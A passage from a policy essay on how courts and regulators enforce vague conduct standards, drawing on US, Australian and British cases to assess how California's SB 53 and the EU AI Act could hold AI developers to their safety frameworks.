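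In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit had "little trouble" rejecting this objection. Criminal laws must give the clearest warning, but a civil law on business conduct gives too little only if it is so vague that it is no standard at all. The statute's test is whether a practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. A company can therefore compare the likely harm from weak security with the cost of improving it. Some cases will be close, but a company has fair warning if it could reasonably foresee a court ruling against it.

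Wyndham partly defeated its own argument by repeatedly insisting that the FTC had produced no interpretation of the law that deserved deference. It would have been entitled to more certainty if the court had deferred to an agency interpretation, but without one the judges applied the more lenient test.

The allegations were also extreme. The FTC said that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network, and that at one hotel the user name and password for a system were both "micros". After the second attack, Wyndham should have realized that a court might consider its security inadequate. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of these practices, and had filed a complaint against another company, CardSystems, over very similar failures. Neither document was binding, but both gave some warning. The judges conceded, however, that it might be unfair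 to expect companies in 2008 to have read the FTC's complaints against other firms.

The Third Circuit was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it did not rule on whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and the company settled later that year. The decision is most useful against a company that took almost no precautions. Leading AI developers test their models, so a dispute with them is more likely to concern whether they tested well enough.

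The three attacks also reduced the problem of hindsight, because the earlier ones warned Wyndham that more could follow. Catastrophes don't come with a series of warnings like this. Near misses could provide them, which is another reason to regret that the state laws require developers to report so few.

### Who decides what is adequate?

If a firm had some safeguards, a court needs a way to judge whether they were enough. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia considered a company that licensed financial advisers in independent practices. Australian law required the company to have "adequate risk management systems" and to do everything necessary to ensure that its services were provided "efficiently, honestly and fairly".

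Between 2014 and 2020, the practices had nine cybersecurity incidents. In the worst, an intruder had access to a server for several months and compromised the personal information of several thousand clients. Inquiries found practices with shared passwords, outdated antivirus software and no backups.

In 2019, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) lost a case against the bank Westpac over a broad lending duty. It sued RI Advice in August 2020. Its statement of claim grew to more than 250 pages, and both sides hired experts. They settled shortly before the hearing in April 2022. RI Advice admitted that its systems had been inadequate and that it had taken too long to improve them. The court declared that the company had broken the law from May 2018, when it learned of the worst incident, until August 2021. RI Advice paid A$750,000 toward ASIC's costs but no penalty, although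 ASIC had originally asked for one.

The two sides still disagreed about the standard. RI Advice objected to ASIC's reference to what the public is entitled to expect, and Justice Rofe agreed that public expectations could not determine what counts as adequate cybersecurity. People may expect a financial company to protect their data without knowing how it should do so. In a technical field, the court should ask what a reasonable person qualified in that field would consider adequate, probably with the help of expert witnesses, and then decide for itself.

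This seems the right approach for AI too, but it requires reliable methods and independent experts, which are both scarce. Relying on experts also gives one profession considerable influence over how much danger everyone else must accept. And because RI Advice settled, nobody cross-examined the cybersecurity experts in court, so the case doesn't show how a judge would choose between them.

### When an order is too vague to enforce

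An enforcer that proves a breach still has to tell the firm what to do next. The FTC failed to do this in its case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program installed on the billing manager's computer against company policy, had exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal information of 9,300 people. A data security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file and tried to sell its services to LabMD. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

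The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners overruled the judge and ordered LabMD to establish a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the Commission's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but they objected that the order set "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

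In LabMD v. FTC, the appeals court imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new data security program lacked some measure, X. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need X, and an equally qualified FTC expert testifies that it does. The order never mentions X, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them. The FTC would need clear and convincing evidence that LabMD had disobeyed the order, a higher standard than most civil cases require, and it could not meet that standard. If the judge simply added X to the order, the FTC might come back for Y and then Z, until the court was helping to run the company. A narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have avoided the problem.

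The Eleventh Circuit was concerned with orders, because a company that violated one could face penalties of up to $41,484 a day at the time. It did not hold that a statute can't require reasonable conduct. Under the FTC's statute, penalties usually follow the violation of a specific rule or an earlier order, so by the time a company faces a penalty, somebody should have explained the general standard to it.

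SB 53 skips that step, so California can seek a penalty the first time a developer breaks its framework, however vague the framework is. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, but a developer would probably cite it and argue that no judge can tell whether its safeguards were "appropriate". The state could answer that the developer chose the word and can hardly complain about a lack of notice. That is a good answer about fairness, but it wouldn't help a judge decide between two experts who disagree about whether the safeguards were appropriate.

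The order against RI Advice suggests a partial solution. It required the company to hire a named cybersecurity firm to identify any further measures needed, and it set deadlines for carrying them out. The standard remained broad, but it was clear who would apply it. RI Advice had agreed to this arrangement, but an unwilling company might object to giving an outsider so much power.

### Two promises under SB 53

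Imagine that a developer has put one of these two sentences in its framework:

- "Before we release a new frontier model, an outside laboratory will run the Calder Biology Test on it."
- "Before we release a new frontier model, we will apply appropriate safeguards against biological misuse."

The test and the facts are invented. The developer releases a model on June 1, but the laboratory doesn't run the test until June 20. The model has a filter that is supposed to block dangerous questions. A week before the release, the developer's testers got past it in 30 of 100 attempts, and a safety researcher emailed managers that it wasn't ready. The developer's two main competitors each use a second filter.

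| What the state must show | Promise of a named test | Promise of "appropriate" safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the promise required on June 1 | The sentence names the test and the deadline | Needs evidence from the rest of the framework, earlier releases, competitors and experts |
| That the developer could have known | It wrote the sentence | It wrote the sentence, but can say it understood "appropriate" differently |
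| What the developer did | The laboratory's records give the date | The test results and emails describe the filter and its failures |
| That this fell short | June 20 is after June 1 | One expert says a 30% failure rate is too high; another says few attackers are as skilled as the company's testers |

SB 53 sets no special standard of proof, so a court would presumably ask whether a breach was more likely than not. The state should win the first case easily. The developer's best defense might be that it had changed its framework. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, and the act does not expressly say which version applies in the meantime. If executives dropped the test on May 30 and published the change on June 25, they could claim that no promise was in force on June 1. The state would reply that a developer must comply with its published framework, and that seems the better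 interpretation.

In the second case, the state would need the internal documents and at least one expert, and could still lose. Yet the second case involves a filter that often fails, while the late test might have shown that the model was harmless. A precise promise makes a breach easier to prove, but the breach may not be the most dangerous thing the company did. A developer could also keep the first promise while giving the laboratory too little time to test the model properly.

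The developer can be separately liable for its public statements. Suppose its June 1 report on the model says it has "completed all the testing in our framework" and "applied appropriate safeguards". SB 53's ban on misleading statements, in California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, covers both claims.

The statement about testing is false. The statement about safeguards is harder to challenge because it is a judgment, but the researcher's email and the 30 failures could show that it was misleading. The FTC made a similar claim against Wyndham, whose privacy policy had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls and "other appropriate safeguards". The FTC alleged that the policy was deceptive because the company did not use firewalls, encryption and other reasonable methods, and the trial court let the claim continue. Vague assurances can therefore be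 false, but this is easiest to prove when the company did very little or privately knew that its safeguards were poor. Unfortunately, this gives a cautious company a reason to discourage its staff from writing down doubts that could be used as evidence.

The ban's exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Legislators added it by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exception would probably cover the statement about testing if the laboratory had wrongly told the company on May 30 that the test was complete, but probably not if a manager had assumed so without asking. A manager who called the safeguards appropriate would need a good reason for disregarding the researcher's warning.

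The exception applies only to statements. Even if everyone at the company honestly believed that the laboratory had finished, the developer would still have broken its promise to test the model before release.

### Why vague wording pays, and how to stop it

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the Attorney General takes half of all breaches of precise promises to court and wins 90% of those cases, while for vague promises the figures are 10% and 30%. If every victory brings the maximum penalty, a breach costs the developer $450,000 on average when its promise was precise and $30,000 when it was vague. The real figures are unknown, but the average penalty would almost certainly still be lower for vague promises, because vague wording makes a case more expensive to bring and harder to win. Penalties alone therefore give the developer a reason to replace the named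 test with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

California's Attorney General can already seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework, and a framework that said only "we will apply appropriate safeguards" arguably describes no approach to the required topics. The state could bring this case from the published text alone, before anyone was hurt. The case would be harder to win against 50 pages of carefully vague text, though New York's requirement for detail would help there.

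Courts could also interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. That rule would have counted against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company called its own wording "ambiguous". But developers might respond by promising less.

Guidance may be the easiest remedy. The FTC's guidebook contained no binding rules, yet it weakened Wyndham's claim that the company had no warning. California's Attorney General could publish examples of safeguards that the office would consider inadequate for a model with dangerous biological knowledge. A developer could disagree but would need to explain why.

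A duty that the developer can't write for itself would work better than any of these measures. Other California laws, including those on unfair competition and public nuisance, already contain such duties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites both.

### Proof in Europe

The European Commission has to prove that a developer breached Article 55 or another duty in the EU AI Act, not that the developer broke its own promise. How the Commission would prove this depends partly on whether the developer signed the Code of Practice.

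If the imaginary developer had signed the Code, the Commission could begin there, because the Code is much more specific than Article 55. For example, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what their models can do, and explain which tiers they would accept. If the developer adopted a framework that promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it would immediately be in breach of the Code. Because the Code is voluntary, this would not in itself infringe the Act. But the developer would lose its simplest way to show compliance, and the Commission could use the breach as evidence that the developer had not managed the risk.

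A developer that hasn't signed the Code can't just wait for the Commission to define an "adequate" alternative. It would have to explain why a filter that failed in 30 of 100 attempts was good enough, and a vague framework would do little to support that explanation. But the Commission would have no agreed text to compare with the developer's conduct, so the two sides might rely on rival experts, as in the hypothetical hearing about LabMD.

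In either case, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The court has not yet decided how much a developer must explain, because the Commission's power to fine these developers is so new.

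## Why did Australia's regulators not take broad conduct duties to court?

Courts can work out what a broad duty requires only if somebody brings them cases. Since the early 2000s, every licensed financial firm in Australia has had a duty to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", which was the duty at issue in the RI Advice case. The conduct regulator, ASIC, was responsible for enforcing it but usually reached agreements with large firms instead of taking them to court.

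Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge, examined the results in a royal commission that ran from December 2017 to February 2019. Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) reduces what the public can expect of financial firms to six norms:

- obey the law
- do not mislead or deceive
- act fairly
- provide services that are fit for purpose
- deliver services with reasonable care and skill
- when acting for someone else, act in that person's best interests.

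Hayne thought the general duty, properly understood, covered all six. He accepted that some cases would be hard to decide, but argued that hard cases at the edge of a rule don't show that the rule has no content.

### Fees for no service

The worst misconduct he found was clear-cut. Australia's four largest banks and the wealth manager AMP sold clients ongoing financial advice, typically a yearly review. They often deducted the fee from the client's investments automatically, so a client who didn't read the statements closely might never notice it. The firms had systems to record this income but none to check that an adviser had done anything to earn it. Many advisers had taken over more clients than they could advise. One subsidiary of the Commonwealth Bank treated the offer of a review as enough to justify the fee.

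The firm kept money from some clients who had no adviser, and it knew that others were dead. When evidence emerged in April 2018 that a Commonwealth Bank company had charged dead clients, other firms checked, apparently for the first time, whether they had done the same.

In October 2016, ASIC estimated that compensation would total about A$178 million for 200,000 customers. By the time Hayne reported, the five groups expected to repay at least A$850 million, including money taken through their superannuation (retirement savings) funds.

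Until Hayne's inquiry, the firms and ASIC had treated all this as poor record-keeping. Hayne described it as taking money for nothing, and thought a jury could find that some of it was dishonest. Dishonest conduct in financial services was already a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years. ASIC does not seem to have considered criminal charges until a witness was asked about them at a hearing in August 2018.

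ASIC announced its investigation in April 2015 and then concentrated on getting customers repaid. It accepted formal undertakings from ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank three years later, just before Hayne began hearing evidence on the subject. It filed its first lawsuit over the fees in September 2018, against two of National Australia Bank's superannuation companies.

### What the settlements looked like

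An enforceable undertaking is a promise that a firm negotiates with ASIC as an alternative to a court case. In their undertakings, ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank acknowledged that ASIC's concerns were "reasonably held" but did not admit breaking the law.

ASIC could also issue an infringement notice, which sets a penalty that the firm may choose to pay. According to Hayne's interim report, quoted in The New Daily (2018), a firm that pays admits nothing, yet its payment prevents the authorities from suing or prosecuting it over the same breach. The insurer AAI paid four notices totaling A$43,200 over advertising for a policy that had earned A$426 million in premiums that year. It had insisted throughout that the advertising was not misleading, but an executive explained that the company generally preferred to pay and move on, so no court decided the question. Hayne concluded that ASIC should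 rarely, if ever, use these notices when deciding whether a breach occurred requires judgment.

The interim report also counted ASIC's cases between January 2008 and May 2018. According to ifa's *ASIC* (2018), a scathing opinion piece in a trade publication for financial advisers, ASIC began 238 criminal and 277 civil proceedings, accepted 194 undertakings, and took 587 administrative actions, such as banning individuals from the industry. Only ten proceedings were against the major banks.

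ASIC replied that it had gone to court twice as often as it had accepted undertakings, according to Investor Daily's *ASIC concedes it doesn't know how to deter misconduct*. That was true overall but not for the major banks, which gave 13 undertakings and faced 10 civil cases. They also received 45 infringement notices, with penalties totalling less than A$1.3 million by ifa's figures, an average of under A$29,000 each. The Commonwealth Bank alone made a profit of A$9.93 billion in the year to June 2017.

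There is a reasonable defense of this record. *In defence of ASIC*, by University of New South Wales academics Free, Kingsford Smith and Harris, argues that a regulator that enforces the law outside court is not necessarily weak or captured. Negotiation also got customers compensation. In the first half of 2018, ASIC (2018) reported A$256.69 million in compensation and remediation, against A$20.44 million in civil penalties.

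Hayne replied that a regulator doesn't have to choose between compensation and punishment. Enforcement often leads a firm to repay its customers, or commit to doing so, before a judge sets the penalty. And repaying customers may cost a firm less than it gained from the breach.

### Why did ASIC prefer to negotiate?

Before March 2019, winning a case on the general duty would have achieved little because breaching it carried no penalty. ASIC could threaten to withdraw a firm's license, but doing this to a major bank would also have harmed its customers, so the threat was hard to believe. ASIC commissioner Sean Hughes (2019) explained in *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission* that many of the matters that ended in undertakings and repayments involved this duty. SB 53's unenforceable principle of "due care" has a similar weakness.

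But the lack of a penalty for breaching the general duty can't fully explain ASIC's caution. Other provisions carried penalties, and ASIC relied on some of them against the National Australia Bank companies six months before the law changed. A court could also find a breach of the general duty without imposing a penalty, as one did in December 2018 in a case about how two Westpac companies sold superannuation.

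ASIC may also have feared losing. Treasury's *Chapter 4*, from a 2015 review of ASIC's capabilities, reports a perception that the regulator preferred cases it would probably win to cases that would test the law. A Senate inquiry had already warned that a high success rate may disguise an agency's reluctance to take on large corporations (Parliament of Australia). The 2015 review added that the documents setting out ASIC's claims could be dense and unfocused.

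Fear of losing is a sensible reason for a regulator to hesitate when the meaning of fairness is disputed, but a much weaker one when a firm has charged dead people for advice. Hayne pointed out that ASIC would usually have evidence when it began a court case, because firms had to report their own significant breaches and ASIC could use those reports in court.

A shortage of staff and money surely also mattered. ASIC administered 11 statutes, and the main one, the Corporations Act, had grown by 178% since 1981. Hayne did not accept that scarce resources justified settling everything by agreement. Negotiation was also slow, with firms arguing with ASIC for years over how to identify and repay their customers. After the inquiry, though, the government gave ASIC an extra A$404 million over four years, so ministers evidently thought money was part of the problem.

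Hayne thought the main reason was ASIC's culture. ASIC's written policies had always allowed it to take tougher action, so he doubted that rewriting them would help. In his view, ASIC's staff began by asking how they could resolve a matter by agreement. ASIC denied that this had been its starting point.

Culture is hard to separate from the other explanations, since an agency with weak penalties and little money for lawsuits will learn to negotiate. The fees scandal is the best evidence that habit had become a cause in its own right. ASIC had strong evidence and a serious criminal offense to consider, but still concentrated on repayment.

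The prudential regulator, APRA, which checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, stayed out of court for a different reason. It told Hayne that its core role was to supervise firms before problems arose, not to punish them afterwards, though it was reviewing its approach to enforcement.

### "Why not litigate?"

Hayne wanted ASIC to start instead by asking, "Why not litigate?" A private claimant may drop a case for any reason, but a public authority that ignores a breach is deciding whether a law Parliament passed will have any effect. ASIC adopted the question as its policy in October 2018. Hughes explained that the policy applied only once ASIC thought that a breach was more likely than not and that a case would be in the public interest.

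LSJ's *Why not litigate?* describes the new policy as a reconsideration of the enforcement pyramid, the escalating scale of sanctions in responsive regulation. Hughes recounted that ASIC, in its response to the interim report, had accepted that it should use the sanctions near the top of the pyramid more often against large institutions. Hayne saw no conflict between the theory and his question, "Why not litigate?" The sanctions at the top are meant for serious breaches by large firms, and ASIC had been treating those firms as if their breaches were minor.

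He considered handing civil penalty cases to a separate agency, whose lawyers would have no continuing relationship with the banks, but decided to give ASIC time to change. ASIC set up an Office of Enforcement and kept that office's staff out of routine dealings with firms as far as possible. In the year to June 2019, ASIC's enforcement investigations involving the six largest financial groups rose by 51%.

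Parliament also added civil penalties of up to A$525 million for companies that breach the general duty on or after March 13, 2019. The penalties did not apply to earlier breaches, so ASIC could not seek them for most of the conduct Hayne had investigated.

### ASIC v Westpac

The best-known court test of a broad duty started before Hayne's inquiry. Australian lenders must assess whether a loan would be "unsuitable", for example because the borrower could repay it only with substantial hardship. In 2017, ASIC sued Westpac over an automated system that assessed home loans using a household spending benchmark instead of the living expenses applicants declared.

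ASIC and Westpac agreed on a penalty of A$35 million in 2018, but Justice Perram of the Federal Court refused to approve it because they had not agreed on how Westpac had broken the law. A regulator and a bank can leave that question open in an undertaking, but a judge must know which conduct broke the law before imposing a penalty.

After a trial, Perram ruled for Westpac in August 2019. The statute required lenders to make an assessment but did not specify how. He reasoned that declared expenses might not show whether a loan would cause hardship, because somebody who dines on wagyu beef and good shiraz can economize to pay for a house. ASIC appealed, and the Full Federal Court ruled against it two to one in June 2020. The government then proposed abolishing most of the responsible lending law, but the bill never passed the Senate.

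On this reasoning, a duty to assess something may leave the quality of the assessment largely to the firm. SB 53 could be read the same way, since it prescribes no method for assessing catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act gives an enforcer a more specific standard to apply, because Article 55 requires evaluations to use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

ASIC had lost another test case two months before Perram's ruling. A storekeeper named Kobelt sold goods on credit in remote South Australia, mostly to Anangu people, an Aboriginal group, and kept customers' bank cards and PINs to collect what they owed. The High Court held by four judges to three that this was not unconscionable. Such a close split over the same facts gave ASIC some reason to be nervous about broad standards.

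### How rules buried the principles

A prosecutor who can choose among dozens of overlapping provisions can easily choose the wrong one. Hayne blamed this complexity on exceptions. Parliament would state a general norm, industries would lobby for special treatment, and firms would then arrange their business to fit the exceptions. For instance, after a general ban on payments that might bias their advice, advisers could still receive certain commissions. Firms also asked for detailed "safe harbor" rules, which let them comply by ticking boxes and left the regulator to decide what good conduct was.

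He recommended removing exceptions where possible and stating in the legislation which norm each detailed rule was meant to serve. The government gave the Australian Law Reform Commission, an independent body that advises on legislation, the larger task of simplifying the law.

The Law Reform Commission's final report, *Confronting Complexity*, which the government published in January 2024, similarly found that the core obligations were hard to locate among definitions, exemptions and detailed prescriptions. Regulations and ASIC instruments had also changed how parts of the Corporations Act applied without amending its text, so a reader could read the Act carefully and still get the law wrong. The Commission proposed keeping the main obligations in the Act, collecting the exemptions in a single legislative order, and moving the detail into rulebooks organized by subject.

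Australian lawmakers surrounded the principle with so many rules that it attracted little attention. ASIC's lawyers, like the American nursing-home inspectors, had too many rules to choose from. This kind of hardening differs from the one Black described in Britain, where guidance and common practice narrowed the meaning of "treat customers fairly".

Simplification would help ASIC choose and explain its cases, but it would not have removed the main obstacle in *ASIC v Westpac*, which was a gap in a fairly simple duty.

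### Did going to court clarify the duty?

ASIC dropped "why not litigate?" as a slogan in 2021, after the government told it to support the economy's recovery from the pandemic. ASIC kept suing large firms, and the courts ruled on the general duty in several of those cases. The defendants contested the first three cases below, and the banks in the last two admitted breaches.

| Case | Conduct | Result |
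|---|---|---|
| Westpac superannuation companies, 2018–19 | Staff phoned customers and steered them into moving retirement savings to Westpac funds | Breach of the general duty |
| National Australia Bank, 2022 | Kept charging fees on regular payments after learning that it had no right to them | Breach of the general duty, and unconscionable conduct |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2022 | Wrongly charged about A$55 million in monthly account fees | Case dismissed |
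| Westpac, 2022 | Six cases, including one about advice fees charged to dead customers | A$113 million in penalties |
| ANZ, 2025 | Four cases, including one about fees not refunded to dead customers | Bank agreed to A$240 million in penalties |

Under the two bank-fee cases from 2022, a bank that overcharges customers because of faulty systems has not necessarily broken the duty, but one that discovers the error and keeps overcharging probably has. Compliance officers can act on that distinction, which no undertaking had provided.

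Going to court also made the duty's meaning less certain. Since 1988, judges had generally read "efficiently, honestly and fairly" as one combined standard. In the appeal over Westpac's superannuation sales, one judge doubted this and suggested that each word might impose its own requirement. In 2021, the Law Reform Commission proposed that Parliament settle the matter by separating the words, replacing "efficiently" with "professionally", and adding examples of unfair conduct.

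The cases with the largest penalties have done less to clarify the law, because the banks admitted the breaches and agreed on the sums. The judge in such a case must still be satisfied that the law was broken, but nobody argues for a narrower interpretation. This also happened, on a smaller scale, when RI Advice settled its cybersecurity case. The banks' admissions do establish publicly that they broke the law, which the 2018 undertakings did not.

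Critics still thought ASIC was too timid. ASIC (2023) told a Senate inquiry that it had reflected carefully on its enforcement culture since Hayne's report. The inquiry concluded in July 2024 that ASIC had failed as a regulator and recommended splitting it in two.

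## Did Treating Customers Fairly and the Consumer Duty improve outcomes?

Australia debated how often a regulator should enforce a fairness duty in court, while British regulators put more effort into supervision. They described the results customers should get and told firms to show they were delivering them, first through the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative and then through the FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023.

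### Treating Customers Fairly

After a series of mis-selling scandals, the FSA announced the Treating Customers Fairly initiative in 2001. It was based on Principle 6, which requires firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. The FSA relaunched the initiative in 2004, relying mainly on guidance, supervision and the threat of enforcement instead of new rules. Black and colleagues considered this a radical change because the FSA used a one-sentence principle to influence product design, which regulators had mostly left alone.

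In July 2006 the FSA set six outcomes for firms to deliver:

- Customers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
- Firms design products for identified groups of customers and market them to those groups.
- Customers get clear information before, during and after the sale.
- Any advice suits the customer's circumstances.
- Products and service are as good as the firm led customers to expect.
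- Customers face no unreasonable barriers to switching, claiming or complaining.

Black and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that nobody yet knew how the FSA would measure these outcomes. The FSA set three deadlines, each more demanding than the last. It reported the results for the first in a May 2007 press release and those for the second in *Treating customers fairly* (2008).

| Deadline | What firms had to show | Share that met it |
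|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Staff, plans and processes for fair treatment in a substantial part of the business | 93% of major retail firms, 87% of medium-sized retail firms, 74% of wholesale firms, 41% of small firms |
| March 2008 | Information that could test whether they treated customers fairly | 13% of 96 larger firms |
| December 2008 | Evidence that they consistently treated customers fairly | Unknown, because the FSA cancelled the review |

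The test became harder between 2007 and 2008 without firms becoming less fair. A firm could meet the first deadline with a plan but needed working measures to meet the second.

Many firms failed to meet the Treating Customers Fairly requirements in 2008 because they measured the wrong things. Some counted how quickly they answered complaints, which doesn't show whether the answers were fair. Others relied on satisfaction surveys that asked, for example, whether the branch was clean. Firms also used surveys to ask customers whether all the risks had been explained, but a customer who had never heard of a risk couldn't know it had been left out.

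The FSA thought that about 80% of the 96 firms could still meet the December deadline. But it had already reported in November 2007 that it saw little evidence of better outcomes for consumers, even though senior managers were taking the initiative seriously. A year later it cancelled the final review to concentrate on the financial crisis, so it never published an industry-wide measure of whether customers were better off.

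The FSA did record some narrower improvements. Insurance Times describes a review of advertisements that had given consumers inaccurate expectations of how much they could save. The FSA contacted the firms, and when it checked again in April 2007, 94% of the advertisements it reviewed were fair and accurate. Here the regulator had identified a particular practice and could easily see whether firms had stopped it.

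### How firms absorbed the initiative

Sharon Gilad, a political scientist, interviewed 61 people between 2008 and 2010, most of them managers at large banks and insurers. *Enlisting Commitment to Internal Compliance via Reframing and Delegation* (Gilad, 2010) reports that most firms did little in the first three or four years of Treating Customers Fairly because they believed they already treated customers fairly. One chief executive asked how the company could have grown from a back room into a leading listed business without knowing how to treat its customers.

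Pressure from the FSA eventually changed this. In 2002, none of its penalty decisions against firms mentioned Principle 6, but by 2007, 67% did. Chief executives received personal warning letters, and then most firms failed the March 2008 review. A project director at one bank recalled that this was when people "really sat up and took notice".

Firms then spent heavily, but compliance staff found it hard to tell colleagues that the company might be unfair, so they asked them to prove that it was fair. *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages* (Gilad, 2012) compares the changes at the 16 firms for which it had enough information. All 16 produced management information for the FSA, typically a spreadsheet that rated the firm red, amber or green against the six outcomes. They mostly used data they already had and set targets close to their existing performance.

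All 16 firms also trained their staff, some with computer quizzes and mugs or mouse mats bearing the initiative's name. A compliance officer who saw posters about fairness at a subsidiary immediately guessed that the FSA had visited.

Eleven firms changed how they designed or reviewed products, mainly by asking customers for more feedback, but few simplified complicated products. Nine adjusted staff bonuses, often by linking them to customer satisfaction. None restructured the commissions it paid to independent distributors, although sales incentives were a major cause of mis-selling.

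At many firms the marketing or customer service department ran the program, and fairness came to mean a pleasant experience. One interviewee was proud that, among customers whose insurance claims the company had refused, 80% said it had treated them fairly. The refusals may have been correct and well explained, or staff may have been polite while refusing valid claims.

Some of the changes probably helped customers. For example, a few firms canceled a salesperson's bonus if the customer withdrew soon after buying. In a 2008 survey, 55% of the larger retail firms said the benefits of the initiative outweighed the costs, though they were judging the benefits to themselves. Gilad calls her counts rough approximations because she asked interviewees which changes mattered instead of working from a fixed list.

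The duty's vagueness doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The few firms that acted early told Gilad they had not found the duty especially ambiguous. Most were medium-sized insurers that already thought they served customers less well than their competitors, so they found it easier to accept that they needed to change.

### Payment protection insurance

Many firms were selling payment protection insurance while they were measuring how fairly they treated customers. According to the FCA's *Payment protection insurance explained*, British firms sold up to 64 million of these policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Customers with "single-premium" policies bought several years of cover in one payment at the start of the loan, and got almost none of this money back if they repaid the loan early. The cover was often limited, and lenders used the profits to offset low interest rates on their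 loans.

Many of the firms Gilad studied sold these policies but did not see the growing scandal as evidence of unfairness. Interviewees described mis-selling as a problem of the 1980s and 1990s, or of other companies, or as something the media had exaggerated. The FSA may have made it easier for firms to think this way. In 16 speeches about the initiative, its officials mentioned senior or top management 165 times and mis-selling only 17 times. Gilad thinks they probably played down mis-selling because firms found it so contentious.

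The FSA knew about the problem, and its 2008 progress report included a case study of a firm whose advisers had not collected enough information to tell whether the insurance suited their customers. But the sales continued until another authority, the Competition Commission, banned single-premium policies and stopped lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. These were bright-line rules that firms could not satisfy with paperwork alone.

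Firms paid £38.3 billion in refunds and compensation for payment protection insurance (PPI) between January 2011 and December 2019, according to the FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*. The FCA counted 32.4 million complaints and called the process the largest consumer redress exercise in British history. Treating Customers Fairly was meant to prevent mis-selling, and it did not prevent this case, the largest. But firms sold many of the policies before the initiative began, so not all of the mis-selling counts against it.

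Broad standards were more useful for getting customers their money back. Three years after the High Court ruled for the FSA against the banks, the Supreme Court held that a lender's relationship with Susan Plevin was unfair under consumer credit law, which lets borrowers sue. She had paid £5,780 for a policy without knowing that 71.8% of the money went on commission. The court did not say how much hidden commission was too much, but the FCA later told firms to presume unfairness if it exceeded 50% of the price.

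### What the Consumer Duty requires

Principle 12, the basis of the Consumer Duty, requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", which is more demanding than paying "due regard" to their interests. A firm isn't responsible for every bad result, because the FCA judges it by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same position.

Binding rules explain the principle. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) sets out three "cross-cutting" rules, which apply to everything a firm does for retail customers. It must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. More specific rules cover four outcomes:

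- Products and services: the firm designs each product for a defined group of customers and sells it to that group.
- Price and value: the price is reasonable compared with the benefits.
- Consumer understanding: customers get information they can understand and use.
- Consumer support: customers can get help, make a claim or leave without unreasonable difficulty.

Every year a firm's board must consider a report on whether customers are getting good outcomes. Oxera's *Consumer Duty board reports* explains that the board's report must include the results of the firm's monitoring and any evidence of poor outcomes. The board's report makes it harder for directors to say later that they didn't know about a problem.

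As with the FSA's principles, customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty, so a court case like Susan Plevin's could not be based on the Duty alone. Consumer groups wanted a right to sue, but the FCA decided in 2022 not to grant it. A customer can still complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

### A fair-value assessment

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 customers against losing or breaking their phones (all figures here are invented). Each pays £120 a year to the shop that sold the phone, and the shop keeps half as commission. To assess value, the insurer first works out where the money goes.

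| Per customer, per year | Now | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid | £18 | £24 |
| Commission to the shop | £60 | £10 |
| Administration | £24 | £24 |
| Profit | £18 | £12 |
| Price | £120 | £70 |

Customers get back 15p in claims for every pound they pay. The price could still be fair, because people also buy insurance for peace of mind and the scheme costs money to run. But the shop receives £60 for a sale that takes its staff five minutes, and the insurer can't identify anything the customer gets in return for most of that money.

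The average also obscures that the policy is nearly worthless to the 30% of customers whose phones are worth less than £150. Because every customer must pay the first £100 of any claim, this group can never receive more than £50 for the £120 they pay. On average they get back £4, compared with £24 for the other customers. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) explains that a product with negligible benefit for customers is unlikely to be fair value, so a small discount would not be enough for this group.

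The insurer stops covering cheap phones, cuts the commission to £10 and reduces the price to £70. The remaining customers now get back about 34p in claims for every £1 they pay. The Duty sets no minimum share for claims and no maximum commission, so it doesn't settle whether that is enough. A supervisor might still ask why a competitor charges £60. But the supervisor and the insurer would be arguing about a few pounds and known costs, which is much easier than arguing about whether the company is "fair".

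The insurer also refuses 40% of claims, often because the customer left the phone unattended. It rewrites the policy summary to make this exclusion clearer. To test the new wording, it has to check whether customers understand the exclusion and whether fewer of them make claims that are refused. Under Treating Customers Fairly, the same company might have reported that nine in ten policyholders were satisfied, even though most of them had never made a claim.

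### Have prices or service improved?

In 2021 the FCA estimated that firms would spend between £689 million and £2.4 billion to prepare for the Consumer Duty, and £74 million to £176 million a year afterwards. It did not estimate the total value of the benefits.

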